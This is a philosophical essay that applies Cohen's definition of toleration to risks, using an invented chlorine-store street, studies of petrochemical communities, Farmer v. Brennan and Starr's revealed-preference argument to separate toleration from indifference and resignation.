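# Tolerating a risk, and how it differs from indifference and resignation

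## What toleration is, and why the word matters when the object is a risk

In the philosophical sense, people tolerate something when they object to it and believe they could stop it, but leave it alone on principle. Most of the philosophical writing is about religions, opinions and ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* gives as typical cases a state that tolerates a minority religion and a parent who tolerates some of what the children do. People also speak of tolerating risks. Safety regulators call some risks tolerable, companies announce that they have accepted a risk, and towns live next to plants that could poison them. It is often hard to tell whether any of them tolerates the risk in the philosophical sense, because several different attitudes produce the same behaviour.

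Suppose four people live beside a store of chlorine, a poisonous gas that waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, and none of them does anything about it. Nora doesn't know what is in the shed at the end of her road. Ivan knows and doesn't care. Rosa knows and hates it, but she is sure nobody could get it moved. Tom hates it too, and he thinks he could make the council close it if he pushed hard enough. He doesn't, because the town settled the site at a public inquiry where he had his say and lost, and he thinks it would be wrong to get by pressure what he failed to get by argument.

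Only Tom tolerates the risk. A visitor who watched the street for a year could not tell this, because all four do nothing about the risk.

### Cohen's seven conditions

The philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen, in *Defining Toleration*, gives the definition that separates Tom from his neighbours. On his account an agent tolerates something when she intentionally and on principle refrains from interfering with it, although she opposes it and believes she has the power to interfere. He splits this into seven conditions:

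1. Agent: somebody does the tolerating, and her behaviour is what counts, whatever her character.
2. Intention: she means to hold back (a parent who doesn't know that his child smokes is not tolerating the smoking).
3. Principle: she holds back for a good reason, such as respect for the other person, and not because stopping the thing would be too much effort.
4. Noninterference: she takes no action aimed at preventing the thing, though she may argue against it.
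5. Objection: she dislikes the thing or disapproves of it.
6. Object: there is something that she tolerates, which may be a person, a belief, a practice or a piece of behaviour.
7. Believed power: she thinks that she could interfere, whether or not she really could.

Nora doesn't meet the intention condition, because she can't intend to leave alone something she has never heard of. Ivan doesn't meet the condition of objecting, and Rosa doesn't meet the condition of believing she has the power to interfere. Tom meets all seven conditions. He would still meet them if the council turned out to have no authority over the store, because Cohen requires only that he believe he has the power to interfere.

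Cohen thinks the seven conditions are together necessary and sufficient, though he allows that some readers will prefer a shorter list. *What Toleration Is* (Cohen, 2004) included an eighth, that toleration happens in "situations of diversity", where people differ from one another, but he later dropped it as redundant. Mary can tolerate Paul's snoring even if everybody snores, herself included, because she objects to being kept awake. Likewise, a neighbour who drives a chlorine lorry for a living could tolerate the danger of the store.

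A risk may be able to fill the sixth slot. Cohen's examples are mostly people and what they do, but he says his list of objects is probably incomplete, and he includes two odder cases. Someone who refuses a painkiller on principle may be tolerating the pain. A gardener who lets a deer eat her flowers may be tolerating the loss of beauty, which Cohen separates from tolerating the deer. A risk seems similar, since it is also an unwelcome condition that somebody could end or reduce. It fits the principle condition less easily, because nobody can respect a probability. Tom instead respects his fellow townspeople and the inquiry they held. Cohen allows for this, and also for a person who simply values not interfering.

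Saying that someone tolerates something leaves open whether they should. Cohen (2013), in *Toleration*, imagines Joe, who leaves his neighbour Herman alone while Herman throws rocks at passers-by, because Joe regards Herman as a bearer of rights. Joe tolerates the rock-throwing, but he ought not to. Cohen explains that the reason that makes restraint count as toleration may not be what would make it morally worthwhile, so a person can tolerate something for a principled but mistaken reason. Tom could be in Joe's position. If the valves on the store are corroding and there is a school downwind, Tom ought to be fighting the risk he is tolerating, despite his scruples about the inquiry.

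### Tolerance, endurance and approval

The words "toleration" and "tolerance" are easy to confuse. As Cohen uses them, toleration is something a person does, while tolerance is an attitude or a virtue, and a person can have either without the other. His example is Jane, who can't stand her neighbour's disco music and grows more aggravated by it, but doesn't interfere because she values non-interference. She tolerates the music but lacks the attitude of tolerance. Someone so easy-going that she objects to nothing has plenty of tolerance but isn't tolerating anything. Ivan is like this about chlorine, and people who met him would probably call him the most tolerant person on the street.

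"Risk tolerance", a phrase common in company policies, means the level of risk that an organisation or a society commits itself not to exceed. This is closer to how engineers use "tolerance", as when a machine designed for a 5 mm screw can also take one of 4 or 6 mm. A board can set such a level without any of its members objecting to the risks below it, so a risk tolerance is not evidence of toleration.

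Endurance causes a more serious confusion, because the Latin *tolerare* meant to put up with or suffer something, and that sense survives when people talk of building up a tolerance to heat or to a drug. Cohen distinguishes the two by saying that people endure what they believe they have to and tolerate what they believe they should, so Rosa endures the store because she believes she has to.

Approval rules out toleration. Cohen points out that people who love Brahms's music are not tolerating it. This is easy to misapply to risks, because people often approve of the thing that brings the risk. Tom may be very glad of clean drinking water and still tolerate the chance of a leak, because he objects to that chance. A climber who picks a route because it might kill her is not tolerating the danger, because she wants it.

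Cohen says he is clarifying concepts and doesn't want to dictate how people talk. So a neighbour who says Ivan "tolerates" the store doesn't need correcting. The strict sense is useful because it distinguishes between Ivan, Rosa and Tom, whom the loose sense treats alike.

### Chance and consequence

In everyday speech, "risk" means, loosely, that something undesirable may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds five technical meanings: the unwanted event, its cause, its probability, its expectation value (the probability multiplied by some measure of how bad the event would be), and the fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities. Expectation value entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from the European Union's AI Act,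 similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

For judging whether someone tolerates a risk, both ingredients matter, and it is better not to multiply them together and throw away the originals. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the chlorine store has one chance in 10,000 each year of a leak that would kill 200 people. The expected toll is

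$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 200 = 0.02 \text{ deaths a year.}$$

A loading bay with one chance in 50 each year of killing a single worker has the same expected toll, 0.02 deaths a year. Yet a reasonable person might object to one risk and be indifferent to the other, or object to both but tolerate only one. Someone who knows only that Tom tolerates "0.02 deaths a year" doesn't know what he objects to. Someone who knows only the chance knows even less, since one in 10,000 could be the chance of something as minor as a bad smell.

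### Real streets

Nora, Ivan, Rosa and Tom are invented, but social scientists have studied people in their position. In *The tenacity of trust in petrochemical communities*, Brown, Mah and Walker (2022) compared what residents living beside the Esso refinery at Fawley, in the south of England, said in focus groups and interviews in 1997 and 2019. The residents knew of the danger. They remembered explosions, worried about rusty equipment and shut their windows on bad days, but they almost never campaigned against the refinery. When it applied to expand in 2019, the council received 120 formal objections, mostly from regional environmental groups outside the area.

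According to Brown and colleagues, this sort of quiet is more common than protest near polluting plants. Other researchers have put it down to economic dependence, uncertainty about what the pollution does, attachment to the place, habit, and powerlessness. For Fawley, Brown and colleagues give most weight to long-standing trust in Esso. (They acknowledge that their 2019 volunteers leaned towards older people with ties to the company, which may have tilted the comparison.)

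Trust is hard to classify. A resident who trusts Esso to keep the plant safe may feel there is little to object to, in which case she is reassured and is not tolerating the risk. Another may object quite strongly but hold back because Esso has been a decent neighbour, pays compensation and sends people to clean the soot off cars. Her restraint could count as toleration. One participant in 1997 said of living there, "I just don't know any different", which sounds like someone who never formed an objection.

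Verbeek (2021), in *Explaining public risk acceptance of a petrochemical complex*, used a survey and a few interviews in two communities next to the Antwerp complex, the largest in Europe. Residents generally knew about the pollution and the health risk, and most accepted the industry, although a significant minority was less accepting. The belief that the industry benefited the community best explained acceptance, while having a job there oneself played no significant part. These residents look more like Tom than Ivan, because they seem to have weighed something. But one resident told Verbeek that the protest movements had died out partly because everyone now knows someone who depends on the industry. He might have meant that people hold back out of consideration for their neighbours' livelihoods or that protest had become hopeless, and the word "acceptance" covers both.

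An older study, Stallen and Tomas's *Public Concern About Industrial Hazards* (1988), gets closer to the seventh condition. It found at least four patterns of response among residents of a heavily industrialised area, named Secure, Accepting, Defensive and Vigilant, with visible anxiety rising in that order. Stallen and Tomas related the rise to how people assessed the threat, what control they thought they had, and their hope of improving the environment by their own action. Control and hope are close to believed power, so what people think they can do about a hazard does seem to vary with how they live with it. The four patterns don't correspond to the four residents, though, because Stallen and Tomas were explaining anxiety, and a person's anxiety is a poor guide to her reasons. Tom would be tolerating the store whether he slept soundly or lay awake listening for the siren.

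### What hangs on the label

Of the four, only Tom has decided whether to interfere. That is the main reason it matters which of them we describe as tolerating the risk.

Because Tom has decided to tolerate the risk, we can ask him why and where he would stop, and his reasons can be bad. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, toleration involves reasons for objecting to something, reasons for accepting it anyway, and a limit beyond which the reasons for rejecting it outweigh the reasons for accepting it. Within that limit, Tom's objection is outweighed but remains, so a change in the facts can give him reason to act on it. Suppose the operator doubles the stock of chlorine without asking anybody. The inquiry never approved that, so Tom no longer has his reason for holding back, and by his own standards he should now go to the council.

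The same news would make Rosa more miserable and give her no new reason to act. She never chose to accept the store, because she had concluded that she had no alternative. She might act if she heard that the council in the next town had closed a store just like this one. A campaigner who wanted the store closed would also have to give Ivan a reason to care and tell Nora what is in the shed.

Ivan may have made a judgement about the risk. Perhaps he once looked up the odds of a leak and found them too small to bother about. He can be asked to defend that judgement, but because he concluded that there was nothing to put up with, he still hasn't considered whether to tolerate the risk.

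After a leak, Ivan, Rosa and Tom could each say "I accepted the risk", but only Tom would be admitting that he let the danger stand when he thought he could have ended it. Official declarations that a risk is acceptable, or that an organisation has accepted it, are ambiguous in the same way. They suggest that someone made a decision, but sometimes nobody minded the risk, or nobody thought anything could be done about it.

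Cohen concedes that motives are often mixed or confused, that it is sometimes nearly impossible to say whether a person is tolerating something or merely resigned to it, and that there may be no sharp line between the two. Tom might talk about the inquiry mainly because that is less painful than admitting he has given up. What he says is some evidence of whether he is tolerating the risk, but what he does when the operator doubles the stock would be much better evidence.

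## Which risk is tolerated, and what would count as stopping it?

Tom says that he accepts the risk from the chlorine store. Before we can judge whether he objects to it, or thinks he could end it, we have to know what "it" is. He could mean any of four things:

- The activity: the waterworks keeps chlorine at the end of his road.
- The chance of harm: gas may escape and kill people.
- The residual risk: some chance of a leak remains after the precautions the operator actually takes.
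- The harm itself: people die of chlorine poisoning.

Tom can take a different attitude to each. He may approve of keeping the chlorine at the end of his road, because he thinks it's a sensible place for it, and still tolerate the chance of a leak. He isn't tolerating any deaths. If the gas escaped and he could reach the valve, he would run to close it, and he wouldn't be going back on his word.

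The four are easy to mix up because "risk" can mean either an unwanted event or its cause. A smoker who says "I accept the risk" could mean the cigarettes, which he enjoys, or the cancer, which he dreads.

The chance and the harm are harder to keep apart for someone who is responsible for many risks. Take the invented figures from before, one chance in 10,000 each year of a leak that kills 200 people, and imagine a minister who licenses 1,000 such stores. She should expect

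$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ leaks a year,}$$

or about one every ten years. Tom can honestly say that he tolerates a small chance and no deaths. The minister can say that about any one street, but across the country she is letting stand something like 200 deaths a decade. She just doesn't know whose.

Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that nobody should consider a risk apart from the benefits of the technology that brings it. That is good advice for a town deciding whether to store chlorine, but to work out somebody's attitude we need to separate the risk from the benefit, because people often answer a question about the risk by praising the benefit. Someone who says "Chlorine saves lives" approves of using chlorine, but may or may not mind the chance of a leak.

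The same distinction applies to Cohen's gardener, who lets a deer eat her flowers. Suppose she leaves the deer alone because she finds it even lovelier than the flowers. Cohen says she isn't tolerating the deer, because she doesn't oppose it or what it is doing. She may still be tolerating the loss of the flowers. Somebody who thinks the waterworks well worth the danger is in the same position. He endorses the waterworks, so he can tolerate at most the danger.

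It is less clear whether he holds back for the right kind of reason. In 2004 Cohen wrote that the gardener's appreciation of the deer could be her reason for tolerating the loss. In his later version, he mentions only the value of the deer, or a value inherent in it. The benefit that comes with a risk seems similar to the pleasure of watching the deer, so Cohen's account doesn't clearly settle whether "it's worth it" is a principle.

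### Rivers, elephants and other people

Some philosophers would say that Tom can't tolerate a risk. Heyd, in *Education to toleration*, argues that we tolerate people, not their actions or opinions, even if ordinary speech suggests otherwise. He compares toleration to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck but never as both at once. We can judge an action on its merits, or we can look at the person behind it and how the action fits into that person's life, and Heyd thinks we tolerate when we switch from the first to the second. On this view, Tom tolerates the operator, or the townspeople who wanted the store, and "tolerating the risk" is shorthand for that. The view also implies that nobody can tolerate the risk that a river will flood, because there is no person behind the river.

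Robert Paul Churchill, whom Cohen quotes, holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks people can tolerate only beliefs, attitudes, behaviour and practices that the people concerned could change. On this view, Tom can tolerate the operator's practice of storing chlorine, since the operator could stop. He still can't tolerate the risk of a flood, because a flood isn't something a person believes or does.

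Cohen rejects both restrictions. Against Churchill, he points out that some racists hate people for their skin colour, not for anything they do. If such a racist refrained on principle from interfering when those people ride the bus with him, he would be tolerating the people themselves, and the trait he objects to is one they can't change. Against Heyd, Cohen gives the example of elephants in southern Africa, which can devastate the land they live on. Someone who doesn't think elephants deserve respect may still think it wrong to poison or trap them. Cohen counts her restraint as toleration because she values not interfering. The examples of the gardener's lost flowers and the pain that a patient leaves untreated extend his view further, because neither is anybody's conduct.

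Villagers who live by a river might hate its floods and be able to pay for a high wall, but not build one because they believe people should let a river run where it will. On Cohen's account they can tolerate the risk of flooding, but on Heyd's and Churchill's they can't. The accounts differ less if the district council decides whether to build the wall. A villager who wants the wall could then tolerate the councillors, on Heyd's account, or their refusal to build, on Churchill's. Many natural risks involve a human decision of this sort, such as where to build, how high to make the defences or whether to warn people.

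Cohen's longer list seems better for risks. The villagers know about the danger, dislike it, think they could reduce it and hold back for a reason, just as Tom does. If we refuse to call this toleration because a river isn't a person, we lose the difference between them and the village downstream that can't afford a wall.

Heyd's view highlights a point that is easy to miss in Cohen's list. Heyd writes in his introduction to *Toleration* (1996) that where other people are concerned, we never strictly interfere with beliefs or actions, but "with individuals and their lives". Tom would have to override the people who run the store and the people who voted for it to get it closed, so he can hold back out of respect for them. The villagers would only be pouring concrete, so although they can have a principle about leaving rivers alone, they have to explain it more fully, and we should be quicker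 to suspect that they just don't want to pay.

### The trouble with half-measures

Toleration requires noninterference, which Cohen treats as all or nothing. He defines interference as any act that even partially impedes or prevents what an agent wishes to do. A householder who runs to keep a trespasser off his lawn but is too slow has tried not to tolerate the trespass and failed, which is different from tolerating it a little.

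Cohen says the same of a gardener who uses "Deer-Off", a spray that repels only some deer, perhaps because an electric fence would cost too much. The gardener isn't tolerating the deer that get through. Another philosopher, John Horton, thinks toleration often comes in degrees, because it can be unclear whether a particular act interferes. Cohen replies that in an unclear case we should say we are unsure whether there is toleration, not that there is a bit of it.

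This makes it hard to say that anyone tolerates a risk, because people who live with a risk nearly always do something about it. Suppose Tom shuts his windows on still days and has persuaded the council to make the operator fit a second valve. British safety regulators go further and don't call a risk tolerable until somebody has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. If taking any precaution rules out tolerating a risk, as spraying Deer-Off rules out tolerating deer, then neither Tom nor the regulators tolerate any risks.

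Tom can shut the windows and still tolerate the operator's conduct, because shutting them doesn't hinder anybody from storing chlorine. But it does reduce the chance that he will breathe the gas, so what counts as interfering depends on which of the four things he claims to tolerate. Cohen's definition of interference refers to what an agent wishes, so it fits only the operator's conduct. A pain or a flood has no wishes to frustrate, so for these we need a broader definition, on which interfering with something means acting to prevent or lessen it.

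The valve counts as interference on either definition. If it cuts the yearly chance of a leak from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, Tom seems to have interfered with nine-tenths of the risk and to tolerate the remaining tenth.

Cohen gives some support for this answer. He imagines three people who disapprove of pornography. One would leave its sale alone, one would confine it to licensed sellers and one would ban it. He says they differ in the scope of what they tolerate, meaning how many acts or kinds of act each would leave alone. The person who favours licences fully tolerates the licensed sales and doesn't tolerate unlicensed ones at all, so toleration can be all or nothing and still cover only part of what somebody objects to.

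People tolerate a residual risk only if they think they could reduce it further and have decided on principle not to. Suppose two gardeners lose the same number of plants to deer. The first sprays the whole garden and wants every deer gone, but can't afford a fence. The second could afford one, but she sprays only the roses and leaves the lettuces to the deer because she thinks it would be wrong to shut wild animals out altogether. She tolerates the deer among her lettuces, while the first gardener simply can't keep them out.

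Unlike roses and lettuces, a probability has no separate parts. If the store leaks, nobody will be able to say whether the leak came from the nine-tenths of the risk that Tom dealt with or the tenth that he left. We can't separate the remaining risk by arithmetic, but we can identify it by the precautions that nobody has taken. If a third valve would help and Tom could get the council to insist on one, but he respects the inquiry's decision to settle on two, then he tolerates the danger that a third valve would remove. He also tolerates the danger that only closing the store would remove, if he thinks he could get it closed. If lorries will go on carrying chlorine past his house to other towns whatever anyone does, he endures that danger.

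An organisation that says it has reduced a risk as far as it can, and accepts the rest, may not have considered every precaution. Safety engineers distinguish eliminating a hazard, which they call inherent safety, from reducing the risk it brings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, a factory that works with inflammable materials could replace them with materials that don't burn, or it could keep them and install fire-extinguishing equipment. Engineers prefer replacement because an unforeseen chain of events can start a fire as long as the inflammable materials are there. A manager who has bought every extinguisher on the market may feel that she can do no more and sound resigned to the remaining risk, but she could still stop it by replacing the materials, which she has never considered.

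The residue may also be bigger than people think. The same entry describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing together is one in a billion. But a single fire could destroy all three valves. Suppose the chance of such a fire is one in 100,000 (another invented figure). The real danger is then at least 10,000 times what the manager believes. She tolerates only the one-in-a-billion risk, because nobody can tolerate a risk they don't know about, and she is as ignorant of the fire risk as Nora is about the shed.

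### Whether people can tolerate a risk they create

Tom and the villagers didn't create the dangers they live with. The operator of the chlorine store may also announce that it accepts the risk, but it is creating that risk.

Cohen finds it plausible that people can't tolerate themselves. He allows an exception for those who think of a self as made up of smaller selves, one of which could tolerate another. Heyd says we can't tolerate ourselves, because toleration means looking past the action to the person, and we can't see ourselves as distinct from what we do. On this reading, the operator imposes the risk, and if anyone tolerates it, it is those who could stop the operator, such as Tom and the council.

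We talk about other cases the same way. When a man drives too fast, his passenger might be tolerating it if she dislikes it and could get him to slow down, but we wouldn't say that he tolerates it himself. It is also odd to describe him as refraining from interfering with himself, since he is just carrying on. He needs a reason for driving fast, which a reason for leaving other people alone doesn't provide.

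There is still a case for a wider reading. The operator would be tolerating the chance of a leak, an unwelcome by-product of what it does, rather than tolerating itself. Cohen already allows that a patient can tolerate a pain in her own body. Suppose she brought on the pain by running marathons, but still dislikes it, has painkillers in the cupboard and refuses them on principle. It would be strange if having caused the pain meant that she couldn't tolerate it.

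A company also comes closer to having the separate parts that Cohen's exception requires. Imagine the waterworks employs a safety manager who can order the tank emptied. She thinks it holds too much chlorine, but she doesn't give the order because the board heard her objections and decided against her by a procedure she considers fair. Her position is much the same as Tom's, so if he tolerates the risk, it is hard to deny that she can too. People inside companies that build AI systems they believe to be dangerous may also be in her position.

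The wider reading of "tolerating" can make imposing a risk sound like patience. The runner's pain is her own, but a leak from the store would kill the neighbours. Heyd says that toleration always involves suffering on the part of the person who tolerates, but an operator's directors may suffer very little if they live in another town. The wider reading still seems defensible for unwanted side effects, provided we say who imposes the risk on whom. The safety manager may tolerate the danger from the tank, but the waterworks is still imposing it on the street, and her scruples don't excuse that. Fischhoff argues that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone it may affect. For the chlorine store, that includes Rosa, who hates it, and Nora, who would have to learn that it is there before she could have a view.

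## Does the speaker object to the risk? Toleration and indifference

When Ivan says that he accepts the risk from the chlorine store, he is telling the truth, but he isn't tolerating the risk, because it doesn't bother him. Cohen gives the example of someone who has no interest in baseball and walks past a game without interfering. We wouldn't say that she tolerates the game. If the players started throwing the ball against her house and it annoyed her, she could begin to tolerate it.

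This doesn't make Ivan worse than Tom. Bernard Williams, whom Cohen quotes, says that people who said they were "tolerating" the gay couple next door would strike us as less than liberal. It would be better if they had no objection. Indifference to a risk can also be the right attitude, if the risk is small enough.

### What Nora would have to know

Nora can't tolerate the store because she doesn't know about it. Cohen says nobody disputes that people must know about something to tolerate it. This is easy to check for most of the things philosophers discuss. For example, people who live next to loud music can hear it.

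People tend to learn about a risk in pieces. Suppose Nora learns that the shed holds chlorine, but thinks of chlorine as the stuff that makes swimming pools smell. She knows the chlorine is there but not that it is dangerous, so she can tolerate at most the chance of a bad smell. To tolerate the risk of a leak, she needs a rough idea of what could happen and how many people it could affect, but she doesn't need to know how probable a leak is (Tom has never seen a figure for it).

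In *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*, Lillehammer notes that someone can be indifferent to a thing under one description and not under another, as when "the person over there" turns out to be a long-lost friend. Ivan might shrug at "a one in 10,000 chance of a release" but be appalled to hear that the gas would reach his daughter's school. We should hesitate to call him indifferent until he has heard the risk described the second way.

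Lillehammer uses the word "indifference" more widely than this and would apply it to Nora too. He separates a lack of awareness from a lack of concern, but says that not caring about something can keep people unaware of it, because they have little incentive to find out. His example is someone who doesn't care what oil exploration does to the environment and so never looks into the arguments. If Nora has walked past a skull-and-crossbones sign every day for ten years without wondering what it was for, her ignorance begins to look like Ivan's attitude.

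### How much objection is enough

Philosophers disagree about what kind of objection toleration requires. Peter Nicholson, D. D. Raphael and Churchill require moral disapproval, which Churchill says must rest on reasons and not on simple dislike. Cohen thinks dislike is enough, and cites Horton and Joseph Raz as agreeing. He points out that we ordinarily talk of tolerating music we can't stand, though we know it isn't immoral. Peter Balint recognises the strict sense of toleration, which requires an objection, but adds a broader one, general permissiveness, which requires none.

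For risks, dislike seems to be the right standard. The villagers who hate floods don't think the river is doing wrong, and Tom may believe that the operator of the chlorine store is honest and careful. If toleration required moral disapproval, Tom would stop tolerating the chance of a leak once he was convinced that the operator was blameless, even though he would dread the gas as much as before. Balint's broader sense includes too much, since it would count Ivan as tolerating the store.

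Dislike is a very easy test to meet when the object is a risk. Practically everybody would prefer a smaller chance of being gassed if they had to give up nothing for it, and Ivan would say so if asked. Cohen warns that disliking something takes more than not liking it. Raz adds that a person is tolerant only if she is inclined or tempted not to be. So an objection to a risk should give the person some inclination to act against it. Ivan wouldn't cross the road to sign a petition against the store, whereas Tom would be at the council offices tomorrow if it weren't for the inquiry.

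To find out what attitude somebody has, we should count unreasonable objections along with reasonable ones. A man who dreads the store because he thinks chlorine attracts lightning does object to it, and we can correct him about the lightning separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, rightly it seems, that if tolerance is to be a virtue, the objection must be at least minimally reasonable, since otherwise a racist who restrained himself would become more virtuous the more he hated people.

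### When indifference is a fault

By Lillehammer's definition, someone is indifferent to a thing in a certain respect if it makes no difference to her in that respect whether the thing is so. A person who is completely indifferent to the suffering of slaughtered animals would think, feel and act the same whether or not the animals suffered.

The phrase "in a certain way" matters because people can be indifferent in one way and concerned in another. Lillehammer's walker will go out whatever the weather, though she would rather not get wet. One board of directors might worry about a leak at every meeting but spend nothing on preventing it, while another might routinely pay for repairs without any member thinking about them. Calling either board "indifferent" without saying in what respect would be misleading.

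Most indifference is harmless, since nobody can care about more than a few facts. Lillehammer argues in *Minding Your Own Business?* that some forms of it are good or even indispensable. If Ivan looked up the odds of a leak and correctly found that they were tiny, he has done nothing wrong by forgetting about the store and worrying about his rotten staircase.

It becomes a fault when the thing ignored deserved concern. Lillehammer, in *Who Is My Neighbour?*, takes the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man, and gives four different explanations of why they might have done so. The four carry over to a manager at the waterworks who does nothing about a corroded valve:

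- Apathetic: she can't be bothered to read the inspection report.
- Blinkered: she is so intent on keeping the water running that she never gets round to the report.
- Exclusionary: she ignores the danger because it falls on newcomers to the town, and passing them over is her way of showing the older families whose side she is on.
- Negating: she has read the report and thinks the people downwind don't matter.

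People inside large organisations should probably worry most about being blinkered. The manager may say sincerely that safety matters to her, and she will feel busy rather than callous. Lillehammer reports that critics of modern bureaucracy see this kind of indifference as almost built into it by the division of labour and the habit of following instructions. He doubts the sweeping version of this claim, because individuals still decide whether to go along.

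He also describes how people can become apathetic. Someone who has tried hard to dress well and always failed may give up on clothes and stop caring about them. Similarly, after another ten years beside the store, Rosa may no longer hate it. Her resignation would then have become indifference, without any change a neighbour could have noticed.

### How courts infer a state of mind

Judges sometimes have to decide whether an official cared about a danger, though they can't read his mind, as Tom's neighbours can't read Ivan's. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). In 1989, federal officials moved Dee Farmer, a transgender woman held in men's prisons, to a penitentiary in Indiana and placed her in the general population. She alleged that another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks. She sued the officials for "deliberate indifference" to her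 safety, the standard courts use to decide whether prison conditions amount to cruel and unusual punishment.

The Court held that an official is liable only if he "knows of and disregards an excessive risk" to an inmate. He must be aware of facts that point to a serious danger and must actually conclude that the danger exists. The Court rejected Farmer's argument that officials should also answer for any danger they should have known about. An official who misses what any sensible person would have noticed may be careless, but he isn't deliberately indifferent.

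The Court borrowed this standard from the criminal law of recklessness. Under the American Law Institute's model statute, reproduced in the UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The words "substantial" and "unjustifiable" limit which risks count. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the law can't punish people for ignoring every risk they know about, and it can't list in advance exactly which ones they mustn't ignore.

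Having required actual knowledge, the Court had to say how anyone could prove it. A judge or jury may infer that an official knew of a danger from the fact that it was obvious. The inference is stronger if the danger was longstanding and well documented and the official had seen the information. He can still answer that he missed it, or that he believed, however foolishly, that the risk was slight. (Farmer had never complained to the officials, and the lower court had treated this as showing that they didn't know. The Supreme Court thought that might have given her silence too much weight and sent the case back.)

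An official can't escape liability by taking care not to find out about a risk. The Court imagines one who knows that diseases spread through blood and that staff are using a single needle for every prisoner's flu injection. He strongly suspects that a subordinate wants to explain the danger, and he refuses to listen. Although there is something he hasn't been told, he differs from Nora because he suspects enough to have a decision to make, and he is avoiding it. NASA's managers faced similar criticism after passing up a chance in 2003 to get pictures of the space shuttle Columbia's damaged wing.

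The Court also looks at what the official did. If he knew of the danger and responded reasonably, he isn't liable, even if the prisoner was harmed.

Despite its name, the test doesn't detect a lack of objection. Suppose a warden knows that a prisoner is in danger, lies awake over it and does nothing. He objects to the risk, but a court could find him deliberately indifferent, because he knew and made no reasonable response. It could reach the same finding if he had held back out of respect for a colleague's authority, and so met all of Cohen's conditions. The state locks prisoners up and takes away their means of protecting themselves, so its officials have a duty to act that Tom doesn't have. Conversely, a warden who sincerely thinks the danger trivial escapes liability, even if he thinks so only because he has never taken prisoners seriously. The Court's way of gathering evidence is worth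 borrowing, which is to examine what the person had been told, what he avoided being told, and what he did next.

### Does society accept whatever it leaves in place?

Some people would say that if a society knows about a danger and could reduce it but doesn't, it has accepted the danger, whatever its members say. On this view, there is no need to study their attitudes. Economists call inferring what people want from their choices "revealed preference". Applied to risk, this approach implies that a new technology should be acceptable if it is no more dangerous than what we already live with.

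The best-known attempt to quantify the idea is Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr argued that society had arrived, by trial, error and later correction, at acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the accidental deaths it causes. If so, accident statistics show where the balance lies. He estimated each activity's risk in deaths per hour of exposure and its benefit in money, and he separated the risks that people choose, such as skiing, from those that other people impose on them.

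Two results became famous. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefit. And the acceptable risk \(R\) seemed to grow roughly as the cube of the benefit \(B\):

$$R \propto B^3,$$

so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous. Starting from a count of about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt power station of the conventional kind, he used that toll as a yardstick for nuclear power. On this reasoning, a nuclear station of the same size that killed fewer than four people a year would be safer than what society had already accepted.

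In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975, a different Cohen) commented on Starr's work. They describe the method as first trying to extract preferences from records of past decisions, and then trying to find in those preferences a normative pattern, meaning a guide to what should be done. The objection condition concerns the first step, which is itself doubtful.

In 1978 Fischhoff and four colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each ought to be. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high. If existing risks showed what people find acceptable, the participants should have said that the levels were about right. Fischhoff and colleagues also objected that inferring acceptable risk from existing risk assumes people knew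 the risks and had safer options, and that it treats the present state of things as a standard merely because it exists.

This is good evidence against inferring acceptance directly from the statistics, but it doesn't show how strongly the participants objected. The seventy-six civic-minded volunteers don't represent the public, and people can tell a researcher that something should be safer without giving anything up. The same caution applies when people tell pollsters that AI worries them. Starr's method leaves out what people say, and the survey didn't measure what they would give up, so both could miss the pull that Raz requires.

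Starr's first step fails even on the neighbours' street, because a statistician using it would have to conclude that Nora, Ivan, Rosa and Tom all accept the store.

### Road deaths

People who defend the argument usually cite road deaths. More than a million people die on the world's roads every year. Governments could prevent most of those deaths by limiting every vehicle to the speed of a bicycle, but none does. The defenders conclude that we have all accepted road deaths, and that it is hypocritical to object to smaller dangers.

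Most people would indeed rather have fast roads and some deaths than slow roads and hardly any, and anyone who says that no benefit could justify a single death should explain why they drive. But the example shows only that our objection to road deaths has a limit. People who reject slow roads might still accept a smaller sacrifice to prevent deaths.

Road deaths in Great Britain fell from about 8,000 in 1966 to about 1,600 in 2023, despite far more traffic. Someone who had applied the argument in 1966 would have concluded that the British accepted 8,000 deaths a year. But they then brought in breath tests, made drivers wear seat belts, and rebuilt junctions and cars. Starr's own account mentions "subsequent corrective steps", and a society that is still taking them hasn't yet shown what balance of risk and benefit it accepts.

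The word "we" also covers people with different attitudes to the risk. Some drivers never think about the danger. Some bereaved parents campaign for lower speed limits, and others have stopped because nobody listened. Many people object to the deaths and think a stricter limit could get through parliament, but don't campaign for one because they don't believe in forcing it on everyone else. The annual number of deaths is the same whichever group is largest, so we can't use it to determine whether a country is tolerating its road deaths.

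### Signs of an objection

Unlike Britain, a country that was indifferent to road deaths might not count them. If the number doubled, nobody in charge would ask why.

Measurement is often the earliest sign that somebody minds a risk, because it takes effort that people rarely make for things that don't matter to them. It isn't conclusive, since an operator may measure its leaks only because the law requires it. How people use the results is better evidence. A manager who reads them, asks about the odd ones and looks for dangers beyond those the law requires her to look for probably cares. If she files them unread, the measurements show only that the regulator cares. Stopping a measurement when the results turn bad is worse than never starting, as the Court's official with the needle suggests.

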